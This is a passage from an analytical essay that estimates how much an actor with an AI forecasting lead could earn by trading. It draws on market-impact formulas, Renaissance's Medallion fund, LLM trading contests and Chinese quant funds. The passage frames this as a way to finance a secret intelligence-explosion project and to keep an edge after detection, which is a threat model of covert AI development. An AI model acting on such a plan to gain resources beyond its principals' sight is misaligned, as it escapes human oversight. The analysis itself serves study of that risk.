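The same reasoning with the square-root law gives a value for an AI lead in the example stock. One fund alone earns $46,000 a day. If a second fund has the same forecast and both trade at once, they earn $40,000 between them. Ten such funds would earn about $13,500 in total, or $1,350 each. The first fund's forecast is equally accurate in every case, but the fund loses 97% of its profit when nine rivals have the same forecast.

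Evidence from hedge funds fits this. *Capacity Constraints in Hedge Funds* (Forsberg, Gallagher and Warren, 2022) finds that a fund's performance falls as the total money in similar strategies grows, but has no consistent relation to the fund's own size.

### Capital and yearly profit

A strategy's break-even investment can be far larger than the profit it earns in a year. In DeMiguel and colleagues' calculation, a strategy with $165 billion invested earns $1.8 billion a year, or about 1.1%, and at the break-even amount of $345 billion it would earn nothing. An AI developer that wants to finance itself needs to know the yearly profit, and the capital that a strategy can hold may be a poor guide to it.

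The difference comes mostly from how long the fund holds each position. If the fund in the example sells every purchase after one day, it needs about $28 million of capital. It earns $46,000 a day, or $11.6 million over 250 trading days, a return of 42% a year. If each purchase instead takes ten days to earn the same 0.5%, the fund holds ten days' purchases at any time and needs $278 million. It still earns $11.6 million a year, but the return is only 4.2%. The strategy's capacity has risen tenfold in capital but not in yearly profit. Kakushadze's formulas also show that if the profit per dollar traded stays the same, halving turnover doubles the capital a strategy can absorb without changing its maximum profit.

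Forecasts over longer periods might earn more if they can predict larger price movements. An edge of 0.5% is a quarter of the stock's daily volatility. Volatility over 25 trading days is 10%, so an equally skilful forecast would have an edge of 2.5%. The most profitable position would be $694 million and would earn $5.8 million. Ten of these a year would earn $58 million, five times as much as daily trading. This estimate is optimistic because the position equals 69% of a day's volume, again far beyond the tested range. It is also doubtful that an AI could predict a month as well as a day, since more of the news that will move the price has yet to happen.

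The slower strategy would also be less conspicuous. After market impact, daily trading in this one stock has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3, while the monthly version has about 0.26, because luck affects the result of ten bets a year far more. The monthly version earns five times as much per year, but someone who saw only its returns would need decades of them to be confident they were not luck.

### How wealth grows under a cap

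An actor that starts with little money can reinvest its profits, and without a limit its wealth would quickly become enormous. Growing from $10 million to $10 billion takes 13.6 years at 66% a year, an extraordinary return for any fund, and three years if the money grows tenfold each year. Market impact eventually limits this growth, because once the strategy reaches capacity, more capital doesn't increase its profit. From then on, wealth grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage.

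The table shows how long it takes to turn $10 million into $10 billion if the strategy can earn at most a certain amount a year. It assumes that surplus money earns nothing and ignores taxes and the actor's other expenses.

| Growth before the cap | No cap | At most $1 billion a year | At most $8 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% a year | 13.6 years | 18.4 years | 13.6 years |
| Tenfold a year | 3 years | 11 years | 3.1 years |

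With a cap of $1 billion a year, the tenfold trader has its first billion after two years and then needs another nine years to reach $10 billion. Its wealth after ten years depends far more on the cap than on its early growth. Because of the cube relation, the cap is very sensitive to the edge. The last column shows the result if the edge behind the $1 billion cap were twice as large.

Real growth would slow earlier than in the table, because a fund's return on each dollar falls as it grows. A fund with very little money loses almost none of its edge to market impact, but at capacity it keeps a third.

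A fund that kept reinvesting everything would do worse still, since it would grow past the most profitable size toward the point where impact consumes the whole gain. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* shows that, in a simple market model, strategies that reinvest their profits grow according to the equations biologists use for competing species. Farmer roughly estimates that markets take years to decades to become efficient. If he is right, a mispricing could pay a constant sum for a long time.

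### Why a skilled fund can show ordinary returns

Outside money can push a fund past its best size much faster than reinvested profits do. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, built a theory of mutual funds on this effect to explain why investors pour money into funds that have done well, even though those funds do not go on to beat the market.

In Berk and Green's 2004 model, fund managers differ in skill, and nobody knows at first how skilled a particular manager is. Investors learn from past returns, so after a good year they raise their estimate of the manager's skill and add money. But the cost of trading rises faster than the size of the fund, so the return on each dollar falls. Money keeps coming in until investors expect to earn no more than they would from a passive investment with the same risk.

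Suppose investors expect a manager to earn an excess return of 6.5% a year before costs, and the fee is 1.5% of assets. Berk and Green assume that total trading costs grow with the square of the amount actively traded. If those costs limit the fund to $1 billion, the manager trades $462 million actively and puts the rest in an index. The active part earns $30 million more than the index would have. Trading costs take $15 million of that and the fee takes the other $15 million, so investors get what an index fund would have paid them.

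If investors later decide that the manager is twice as skilled, the fund grows to $4 billion and the fee to $60 million, while the investors' excess return is still zero. The manager's income rises with the square of skill here, instead of the cube, because this case makes a different assumption about costs. In both cases the whole gain goes to the person with the rare skill, because investors' money is easy to find.

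An outsider who looks only at such a fund's returns after fees would therefore conclude it has no skill. Berk and Green chose values for the model that roughly reproduce how many funds survive and how investors move their money. These values imply that about 80% of managers can earn more than their fees, at least on the first dollar they manage. That estimate depends heavily on the model being right, and others have disputed it. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* tests the assumption that size hurts returns by comparing funds just above and just below the cutoffs for a better rating from the research firm Morningstar. Small differences in past returns can determine which side of a cutoff a fund falls on, and the better rating brings in money. The paper finds little evidence that the extra money lowers returns.

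This is a serious problem for the theory as an account of ordinary mutual funds. It matters less for a fund trading quickly on a forecast about particular stocks, because the evidence that large orders move prices is much stronger there. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, makes the narrower criticism that the model mishandles what happens when investment gains or losses move a fund away from its best size. He proposes another model that also fits investors' behavior.

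A fund can avoid the problem by refusing new money. In the one-day version of the example, a fund that stays at $28 million keeps its 42% return. If outsiders could add capital freely and the manager traded all of it, they would keep adding until the fund reached $62.5 million and earned nothing, even before fees. Some managers do turn money away. ADAPT Investment Managers, a Swiss firm, closed to new capital at around $2 billion after gaining nearly 16% in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds close to new capital after year of strong performance*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources.

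Closing a fund to new investors is often not enough to keep its returns high. *Performance of Mutual Funds Before and After Closing to New Investors* (Manakyan and Liano, 1997) found that mutual funds did better in the three years before they closed than afterwards. Some had probably been lucky before closing, and others may have closed only after growing too large. A closed fund also keeps growing from its own profits. At a return of 42% a year, its capital doubles in two years, so it has to keep paying out its profits to stay at its best size. An AI developer trading its own money would have no outside investors to turn away, and it could spend the profits on computers.

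## Renaissance's Medallion fund and its size limit

Medallion, run by Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known fund that trades only its insiders' money. The mathematician James Simons founded Renaissance in 1982. Medallion has beaten its competitors for so long that it is probably the closest real example of the kind of lead an AI could give a trading firm. Renaissance deliberately keeps the fund small.

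Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches ... Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*, reports that Medallion's returns averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year. The figures come from *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. Oster and Burton (2024), in *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds*, put the average after fees at almost 40% a year from 1988 through 2023. Bloomberg's 2016 profile, *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, reports weaker early results, with a gain of 8.8% in 1988 and a loss of 4.1% in 1989. The loss must be after fees if Zuckerman is right that the fund had no losing year before fees. In 1990 Simons's team switched to short-term trading only, and the fund gained 56% after fees.

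Simons decided early that too much money would destroy the returns. He stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993 and removed the remaining ones in 2005, which left employees and a few people close to the firm. He also raised the fee on profits from 20% to 44%, while keeping the fee on assets at 5%. Renaissance pays out the profits every six months, and in 2016 this kept the fund between $9 billion and $10 billion.

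### The profit in dollars

An average return of 66% on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year. That average includes years when the fund was much smaller, so it might overstate what $10 billion can earn. But Whyte notes that returns after fees were above 29% in every year from 2010 to 2018, when the fund held about $10 billion. With fees of 5% and 44%, a return of 29% after fees requires about 57% before them, or $5.7 billion a year. The fees go to Renaissance's owners, so the return before fees is the relevant one for an AI developer trading for itself.

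The forum post on secret intelligence explosions put the cost of such a project at $10 billion to $100 billion. Medallion's profits would cover the low end in a year and a half and the high end in about fifteen years. The fund also took a long time to become that profitable. Bloomberg counted about $55 billion of profit over its first 28 years, an average of about $2 billion a year.

Medallion's percentage returns are much more impressive than its dollar profits. Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calculated that $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, before fees. At the same rate, $1 million would have become almost $4 trillion. No investor could have earned these sums, because Renaissance would not let the money accumulate.

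The payouts are the best evidence that the strategy has a size limit. If Medallion had kept its profits from 2010 to 2018 and gone on earning 29% after fees, its $10 billion would have grown to about $99 billion. The people who decided against this had their own money in the fund, and they would hardly have turned down 29% a year if the extra money could have earned it. (They had other uses for money too, including yachts and an indoor riding arena, but probably not for $89 billion.)

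Borrowing also increases the percentage return. Filings with the US Department of Labor show that Medallion's equities group, which earns most of the profit, used leverage of four to five times its capital. If the whole fund did the same, its $10 billion of capital supported $40 billion to $50 billion of positions, and the $6.6 billion profit was a 13% to 17% return on those positions. With less borrowing and more capital, Renaissance could have held the same positions and made about the same profit, but its percentage return would have been much lower.

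The size limit also about doubled in the decade to 2016, which either larger markets or better forecasts could explain. Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so an AI with twice Medallion's edge in the same markets would earn about $53 billion a year, if the square-root law still holds for such large trades.

### Many weak forecasts

Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. In the earlier example of a $100 share that moves $3 either way, a trader with that accuracy would earn an average of 4.5 cents per share before costs. The bid-ask spread in that example cost 4 cents, so a trader with ordinary costs would keep half a cent.

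Low trading costs are therefore essential. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that he doesn't know how Medallion executes its trades but assumes it does so extremely well. According to Bloomberg, researchers who came to Renaissance from IBM worked on execution costs and how the fund's own trades moved prices, which other quantitative traders describe as a particularly hard problem.

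A trader with a weak forecast also needs to make many trades to profit reliably. Over 1,000 independent trades, someone who is right 50.75% of the time still has about a one in three chance of losing money before costs. Over 100,000 trades, the chance is about one in a million. Steven Rosenthal of the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, told the US Senate that Renaissance's funds made more than 100,000 trades a day. Many of those were presumably parts of larger purchases, so the number of independent bets was much smaller. Even so, the volume of trading makes it less surprising that Medallion's largest fall in one five-year period was half a percent.

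Mercer added that "you can make billions that way", but the hit rate alone wouldn't earn that much. With an edge of 0.045%, the most profitable trade under the formula is to buy $225,000 of the example stock a day, for a daily profit of $34. Five thousand such stocks would earn about $42 million a year, and borrowing wouldn't raise that figure. Medallion must therefore win more when it is right than it loses when it is wrong, or put more money behind its better forecasts, or else Mercer was counting every small order as a trade.

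At a conference in 2013, Peter Brown, who ran Renaissance with Mercer, gave an example of a weak signal: the French stock market is slightly more likely to rise when Paris is sunny. The signal earned little, but Brown said that strong signals with an obvious explanation would have disappeared long ago, so Renaissance used about 90 people with doctorates and 10,000 processors to search for weak ones. In a 2000 interview, Simons described the next step, which was to determine whether each new idea was really new or already contained in what the team had.

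Renaissance's equities group needed four years to get its system working, according to one former researcher. In August 2007, when several large quantitative funds had to sell at once, Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its money, within days. Its managers were close to selling positions themselves when prices recovered, and the fund ended the year up 85.9%. Spreading money across thousands of small bets gives limited protection if other funds hold the same positions and have to sell them.

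### The funds open to outsiders

Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, three of which held about $26 billion in 2016. The table compares two of them, Institutional Equities and Institutional Diversified Alpha, with Medallion. The 2016 figures come from Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), the 2018 figures from Whyte, and the 2020 figures from Oster and Burton. The latest figures come from Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*, which relays a Bloomberg report and gives no figure for Medallion.

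| Period | Medallion | Institutional Equities | Institutional Diversified Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| 2018 | 76% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| 2020 | 76% | double-digit loss | double-digit loss |
| January to October 2026 | – | 12.3% | 22.4% |

The Medallion column appears to mix returns before and after fees. The 25% is after fees and contradicts Zuckerman's figures, which are above 29% for every year from 2010 to 2018. The 76% for 2018 is probably before fees, and would be about 40% after them. If so, the gap in 2018 was smaller than it looks, though still very large.

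By April 2020, Medallion was already 17 to 19 percentage points ahead of Renaissance's public funds, according to Whyte's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* (2020). The public funds have done better lately, if unevenly. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) reports that Institutional Equities lost about 4% in the first half of 2026 and then gained 9.2% in July.

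The public funds' losses in 2020 must have come mainly from holding different investments from Medallion's, so the gap in returns is a poor measure of how returns fall when a strategy gets bigger. Zuckerman reports that the public funds follow different strategies from Medallion's, and the results support him. Market impact would shrink the gains of an oversized copy of Medallion. But a copy so large that impact turned a 76% gain into a double-digit loss should have lost money in ordinary years too, and the public funds made money in 2016 and 2018.

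Medallion's limited capacity explains why Renaissance offers outsiders a different strategy. If Medallion's strategy could earn 66% on another $26 billion, fees of 5% and 44% would bring the firm about $8 billion a year. Renaissance knew that outsiders would pay high fees because it had already charged them, so it would hardly pass up this income unless the strategy could not invest the extra money as profitably.

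### Cornell's puzzle and the replies

Cornell published his calculation in a short December 2019 paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* He checked whether known kinds of risk could account for the returns and found no convincing explanation. He concluded that Medallion contradicts the efficient market hypothesis more clearly than anything else he had seen in his career. He wrote that the returns stretch even superior trading skill "to the limit" as an explanation.

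He also compared Medallion with perfect foresight. An investor who knew every month whether US shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two, would have turned $100 into $331,288, about a thousandth of Medallion's result. Medallion could earn more because it holds thousands of positions at a time and borrows heavily, while the investor with perfect foresight makes only 372 decisions in 31 years, all about one market and without borrowing.

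A hedge fund consultant who read the paper told Whyte that Medallion is really a technology business, which needs some capital but not a lot, and that Cornell should have compared it with high-frequency trading firms such as Hudson River Trading. Zuckerman stressed cheap and plentiful leverage. These two points largely explain why the percentage return was so high, but not why competitors failed for so long to erode profits of $6 billion a year. Kenneth French, an economist known for his work with Eugene Fama, suggested that "they're just better than the rest of us". Neither Cornell nor the others Whyte interviewed could name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long.

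Calvello (2020) replied to Cornell in *The Medallion Fund, Skepticism, and a Failure to Comprehend*, published in the trade magazine *Institutional Investor*. He argued that Cornell was puzzled only because he assumed that investing is a human activity whose results human reason must be able to explain. Calvello pointed to AI systems that learn without human data or expertise, and objected that nobody has shown markets to be too noisy for such systems.

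He offers no evidence that Medallion works this way. Brown and Simons describe people looking for signals and deciding which to add. Renaissance did hire Brown, Mercer and others from an IBM group that had trained a computer to translate French using the Canadian parliament's bilingual records, so statistical learning has long been part of the method. But nobody outside the firm can say how much of the profit it accounts for. More than thirty years after Medallion started, professional investors and finance professors could see its returns but still disagreed about whether they came from skill, leverage, low costs or something like AI.

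### How the profits became public

Information about Medallion's returns always got out. In the early 1990s, its clients could call a Manhattan phone number and hear a recording of the monthly figures. After outside investors had left the fund, the information came from journalists, official filings and a tax dispute.

The dispute concerned basket options, in which a bank held a large, constantly changing collection of shares while Renaissance directed the trades and owned an option that paid out the profits. US law taxes gains at a lower rate on assets held for more than a year. The fund might hold a share for days, but it could hold the option for over a year and claim the lower rate. Rosenthal gave his figure of 100,000 trades a day when he testified on this question to a Senate subcommittee in 2014.

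The subcommittee found that Renaissance had put more than $34 billion through such options and may have avoided more than $6 billion in tax, according to Accounting Today's *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*. For much of the period, the top US tax rates were 35% on short-term gains and 15% on long-term ones. Given the difference between those rates, the tax estimate alone implied roughly $30 billion of profits. Brown defended the options, saying they protected the firm in case its models failed and also let it borrow more. In 2021, according to press reports, current and former Renaissance insiders agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle with the tax authorities.

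Zuckerman's book then reported the yearly returns, despite what a review from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, calls the firm's "impenetrable silence".

Competitors could learn from all this how much Medallion earned, roughly how much it borrowed and how often it traded, but not which signals it used. A rival would have gained almost nothing by learning about the sunny days in Paris, and no single discovery was worth stealing. People who knew the whole system seldom left. Renaissance invests a quarter of each employee's pay in Medallion for four years, and when two researchers announced in 2003 that they were moving to the hedge fund Millennium Partners, it sued them and their new employer, then settled out of court. Harvey still thought in 2020 that it was "just a matter of time" before others worked out the algorithms, but they evidently had not done so yet,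 since Medallion gained 76% that year.

Publicity didn't stop the trading either. The tax settlement was expensive, but it concerned how Renaissance reported its profits. According to Simons, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, found nothing wrong when it looked at the firm after the Madoff fraud. Investors who were losing money to Medallion could read about its returns but couldn't easily refuse to trade with it, because orders on an exchange are anonymous.

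Medallion's case suggests that an AI developer could keep its advantage after being detected, as long as nobody could reproduce its method. But Medallion's rivals had to rediscover thousands of small patterns one at a time, while an AI developer's rival could catch up by training an equally capable model, without learning anything about the developer's trades.

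## What AI systems have earned in trading so far

Medallion's profits come from decades of specialist work, so they are little evidence for or against the first premise, that a more capable general AI would forecast prices better. Three uses of AI provide more direct evidence. General language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, have mostly done badly when running a trading account alone. They have done better when choosing signals for a larger system that does the trading, but only in simulations with small sums. Some of the quantitative funds that train specialised machine-learning models on market data have earned a great deal, although outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from AI.

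### Language models trading alone

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, a series of contests that the startup Nof1 runs with real money. The first, in autumn 2025, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

Nof1 then held four contests in US technology stocks, giving each of eight models $10,000 per contest. The models together lost about a third of the money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* (May 2026). *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, apparently a student project, lists the models as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3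 Max. It gives the contest dates as 20 November to 3 December 2025, a period with only nine US trading days.

In a contest that let the models see how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20 achieved the best result with 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models trade too often, choose the wrong position sizes and mistime their trades. Trading costs probably explain much of the overall loss, since random trading without costs would break even on average. But the models may also have made the same losing bets, because they all traded the same few stocks in the same two weeks.

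Nine trading days are far too few to measure skill. Even a trader with an excellent Sharpe ratio of 2 would lose money in more than a third of such contests. Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 trading contests between AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. The median is more informative because one of several models will often make a profit by luck. Moran considers most of the contests too short and noisy for firm conclusions, and he expects the same models would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading.

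Newer models have not clearly done better. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran 91 simulations in which one of six models managed $100,000 and chose among 56 large US stocks once a week. In the simulations covering January to November 2026, no model gained more than 8.1% on average, while an S&P 500 index fund gained 12.1%. The models kept much of their money in cash, which lowers returns in a rising market. Wang therefore also estimated the models' alpha, the return left after subtracting what their exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. This alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

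The individual decisions were no better. Half of the 9,101 purchases and sales came out ahead of the index over the next five days. Replacing each chosen stock with a random one from the same sector made little difference. The five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with good news, but two of the models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them with another company's.

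Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so his results provide little evidence of how the strongest ones would perform. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The runs' average result and the individual decisions are better evidence than this lack of significance.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks. The simulation covered January 2024 to April 2026. Five models beat the index's 36.9% gain, and Qwen3.6-Plus gained 85.3%. But nearly all of the profit came from exposure to the market and to styles such as momentum. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose choice of individual stocks added to its return, by 0.2 percentage points over the whole period.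 Stock choice lowered the other nine models' returns by between 0.7 and 77.8 points. The four worst models also traded the most.

The language models in this test were given only prices and trading volumes, so they couldn't use their most obvious advantage, the ability to read company reports and news. Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 conventional machine-learning models, which they had trained on earlier Chinese prices. The best gained 86.6%, about the same as Qwen, but its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. The best of 18 models will look good partly by luck, but general ability still gave the language models no clear advantage over much smaller models trained for the task.

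Several other tests had similar results. *PortBench* (2026) compared portfolios chosen by language models with portfolios that put equal amounts in every asset. The models' portfolios failed to achieve a higher Sharpe ratio in 55 of 120 comparisons, close to the half expected by chance. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live US stock contest with simulated money, in which models that could explain finance well often struggled to trade profitably. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which a Qwen model traded users' cryptocurrency for 21 days, and a second group of mostly simulated accounts from June to August 2026. The agents could not predict the direction of prices in either group, and the second group lost money.

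A language model can easily be credited with trading returns it did not produce. For example, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their trading system gained 34.5% in less than six months, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The system can use language models as analysts, but the account that earned this return followed fixed fallback rules and traded with simulated money.

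Public results may also be unrepresentative. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that no AI trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge. But he expects people to stop talking about their bots once they start to work, because trading profits are worth more than extra followers on social media. If he is right, the public record will consist mostly of failures even after some private systems succeed. That record is good evidence that an ordinary customer cannot yet hand an account to a chatbot and expect to beat the market, but much weaker evidence about what an AI developer could do in private.

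### Why backtests flatter language models

Funds normally backtest a strategy, meaning they run it on past prices. Backtests of a language model are unreliable if they cover years in its training data, because the model may already contain information about what happened next. Wang measured this by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and averages zero when they are unrelated.) It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, and Wang could not rule out that it was really zero.

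Useful trading signals often have correlations below 0.1 with future returns, so a model that remembers even a little about the test period could make very large profits in a backtest. Telling the model not to use its memory doesn't reliably prevent this. Zhu and colleagues instead replaced stock names and dates with codes. When one model could see real stock names, it recommended buying a company as a "defensive blue-chip", although the only other data it had was prices. Given the same prices without the names, it declined to trade in all 25 trials. Zhu and colleagues also asked ten models to identify the disguised stocks and dates, and none got both right more than 1.5% of the time.

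Hiding company names makes the test fairer but less realistic, because knowing the company is part of a good analyst's skill. The alternative is to test only on dates after the model's training data ends, but this leaves a short test period that starts over with each new model.

A backtest can also trade on news before it was published if it matches news to prices by date alone. US exchanges close at 4 p.m., and many companies publish their results shortly afterwards, so the backtest can buy at the 4 p.m. price because of a headline from 4:05. On 2026 data, Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good earnings news and sold short after bad. With the dating mistake, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When he used the real publication times and traded at the next opening, it lost 0.07%. The false edge was about as large as that of the imaginary AI that is right 55 times in 100.

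An AI developer could not be sure from backtests that its own newest model can trade either, so it would have to find out by trading. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of returns for its average return to be two standard errors above zero. A strategy with a ratio of 2 needs about one year, and one with a ratio of 4 needs about three months. A developer would therefore recognize a very large advantage quickly, but it might not know for years whether it had a modest one.

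### A language model that chooses signals

Language models have done better with a narrower task. Alpha-R1, a system from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), uses a small language model only to decide which trading signals to trust on a given day. Several of its developers, at the Chinese AI company StepFun, also worked on Zhu and colleagues' test of models trading alone, which had discouraging results.

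The signals come from a published collection of 101 formulas that rank stocks using data such as past prices and trading volumes. Jiang and colleagues kept the 40 that had predicted returns best from 2020 to 2023. Each morning, the language model reads a summary of recent prices and news, along with a description of when each formula tends to work, and selects up to ten formulas. A fixed equation then combines them into a predicted return for every stock. The system buys the ten stocks with the highest predicted returns and holds them for five trading days.

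Jiang and colleagues trained the model on 2024 data by reinforcement learning, which made selections more likely if they had led to higher returns, and then tested it on 2025 data. The training data for the system's language models ended by November 2024, so memory is unlikely to explain the results. The table gives the returns in four groups of stocks, two American and two Chinese, before the cost of market impact. The S&P 500 and CSI 300 contain large companies, and the Russell 2000 and CSI 1000 contain smaller ones. The last column gives Jiang and colleagues' estimate of how much money the strategy could practically manage.

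| Stocks | Alpha-R1, 2025 | Buying and holding the index | Practical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 47.9% | 19.3% | about $30 million |
| Russell 2000 | 80.5% | 13.8% | about $1 million |
| CSI 300 | 40.6% | 22.2% | about 100 million yuan ($14 million) |
| CSI 1000 | 73.5% | 32.5% | 10–100 million yuan ($1.4–14 million) |

Without the reinforcement learning, the same language model earned 12.9% in the S&P 500 and 15.4% in the CSI 300, less than the indexes returned. So the model's general ability was not enough to beat the indexes, and the gain came from training it for this task.

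The ceilings follow from the square-root law, with a constant of 0.5. In the S&P 500, market impact would cost a $10 million fund 4.5 percentage points a year, a $100 million fund 14.3 points and a $1 billion fund 45.1 points. Jiang and colleagues overstate the impact by sizing each order as if the fund invested everything in one day, but understate it by counting only purchases, and the two errors roughly cancel. If the strategy really beats the index by 28.5 points before impact, profit peaks at a fund size of about $180 million, where impact takes two thirds of that gain. The fund would then earn about $17 million a year more than the index, which is less than Medallion makes on an average trading day.

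The highest returns came from the stocks that could absorb the least money. The typical Russell 2000 stock that Alpha-R1 bought had a daily trading volume of only $3.8 million, so a $10 million fund's orders would have exceeded a full day's volume in many of these stocks. Holding more than ten stocks would let a fund invest more money but would probably lower its return. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on the S&P 500, the return was 47.9% with ten stocks and peaked at 176% with two or three, which suggests that the system's top few choices were much better than the rest.

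Even the small-scale profits are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the S&P 500 return runs from −4.5% to 121%, so one year of results doesn't rule out a loss. The results in all four groups also fall short of the usual standard of proof once Jiang and colleagues adjust for the number of variants they tried. However, they chose the main settings before the test, and other settings would have produced much better results, so they are unlikely to have deliberately selected settings that made the results look good.

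Practitioners also prefer to give AI narrower tasks. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm, says in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* that AI is most useful for exploring and implementing experienced researchers' ideas. He doubts it can find good ideas itself, because its training data contains very few examples of good research on trading signals and a huge number of bad ones. This is plausible for current models, but it may not hold for a future AI that could learn from its own trading results, as Alpha-R1 does in a small way.

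### Machine learning at Chinese quantitative funds

The largest sums in this evidence belong to China's quantitative funds, which choose investments with statistical models. In 2025 they beat funds run by human stock pickers by more than 20 percentage points, according to *China quant funds draw billions as AI trounces human traders*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Their assets more than doubled in less than a year to over 2.6 trillion yuan, roughly $370 billion. Ubiquant, one of the largest, raised 2.6 billion yuan for a new fund in under two hours. Another, Lingjun, gained more than 70% on average in 2025.

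The report credits the funds' rapid adoption of AI, but its details also support other explanations. Chen Xu of the technology provider BigQuant says quantitative funds won because they cover thousands of stocks, while human managers study a few in depth. Computers could do this long before the current AI boom. Covering thousands of stocks also means owning many small companies, and that year the CSI 1000 index of smaller companies gained about ten percentage points more than the CSI 300 index of large ones. If quantitative funds mostly held smaller companies and human managers mostly held large ones, that could explain up to half of the gap. Lingjun had also tightened its risk limits after a crisis in early 2024, when its models placed a large batch of sell orders and the exchanges penalised it.

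Index-enhanced funds are a fairer measure of skill, because they hold roughly the stocks in an index and try to beat it by adjusting how much of each they hold. They beat their indexes by an average of 4% in the first four months of 2026, less than half the figure a year earlier. Only 14% of them have beaten their index every month since October 2025.

If assets doubled while the excess return halved, the total profit from beating the index stayed about the same. The comparison is rough because the asset figure covers all quantitative funds and the return figure covers only one type. But a steady total is what one would expect if the funds were competing for a limited amount of mispricing. It also resembles Berk and Green's model, in which investors keep giving money to a skilled manager until the advantage disappears.

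This shows that specialised machine learning can be part of a very large business, and that the advantage can shrink within months when rivals have similar tools. But it is not evidence of how long an AI lead would last, because many Chinese funds have similar technology and recruit from the same universities.

### Why prices are hard to predict

Market data gives AI much weaker feedback than most tasks at which it has improved quickly, where a good answer is clearly better than a bad one. Alpha-R1 used the best 40 of 101 formulas, and in 2025 their average rank correlation with the next five days' returns was 0.065 in the S&P 500 and 0.084 in the CSI 300. A correlation of 0.084 accounts for only about 0.7% of the variation in returns. Because of the remaining 99.3%, a useless formula can look better than a useful one for long periods.

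So much noise makes it hard to filter out the false signals Simonian warned about. Taylor told Hedgeweek that AI-generated signals often greatly improve results in historical simulations but add much less in live trading, even when researchers follow strict rules meant to prevent this gap.

The patterns also change. In Wang's simulations, a simple rule that buys stocks in a rising trend gained 67.4% in 2020, lost 5.9% in 2022 and gained 19.0% in 2026. An AI that learned from 2020 alone would have greatly overestimated this rule's returns. The language models did badly when the market turned in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak and only 14% at the March low, so they missed most of the recovery.

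Some patterns become less profitable because people trade on them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 signals from academic papers. Compared with the original papers' data, profits from trading on the signals were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% fall is an upper limit on how much of the original profit was a statistical accident, since some of the fall may have come from investors who already knew about the signals. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall to investors who learned of the signals from the papers and traded on them.

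News loses its value much faster. Wang found that an hour after a headline appeared, any further price response was too small to measure. A trader who only reads the headline correctly would have to act within that hour, while one who works out consequences that others miss has more time.

An actor with an AI lead could keep its signals secret and avoid the losses that follow publication, but rivals might find the same signals independently. The actor would also lack the private records that established funds use to predict their own trading costs. Amadeo Alentorn, who runs a $30 billion quantitative business at Jupiter Asset Management, told Hedgeweek that his firm has collected data live for 20 years and that nobody can buy its cost records. He has an interest in saying newcomers cannot compete, but Hey and colleagues' results support him on costs, since a trader who underestimates market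 impact can lose money even with accurate forecasts. An AI developer might therefore do better to buy or partner with an existing trading firm than to start its own, although more people would then know about the AI.

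## How much all markets together could yield

A fund that can earn only $46,000 a day in one stock could earn billions a year by trading thousands of stocks. Trading firms' results show how much the most successful traders earn now, and the capacity formula gives a rough estimate of how much more a trader with better forecasts could earn.

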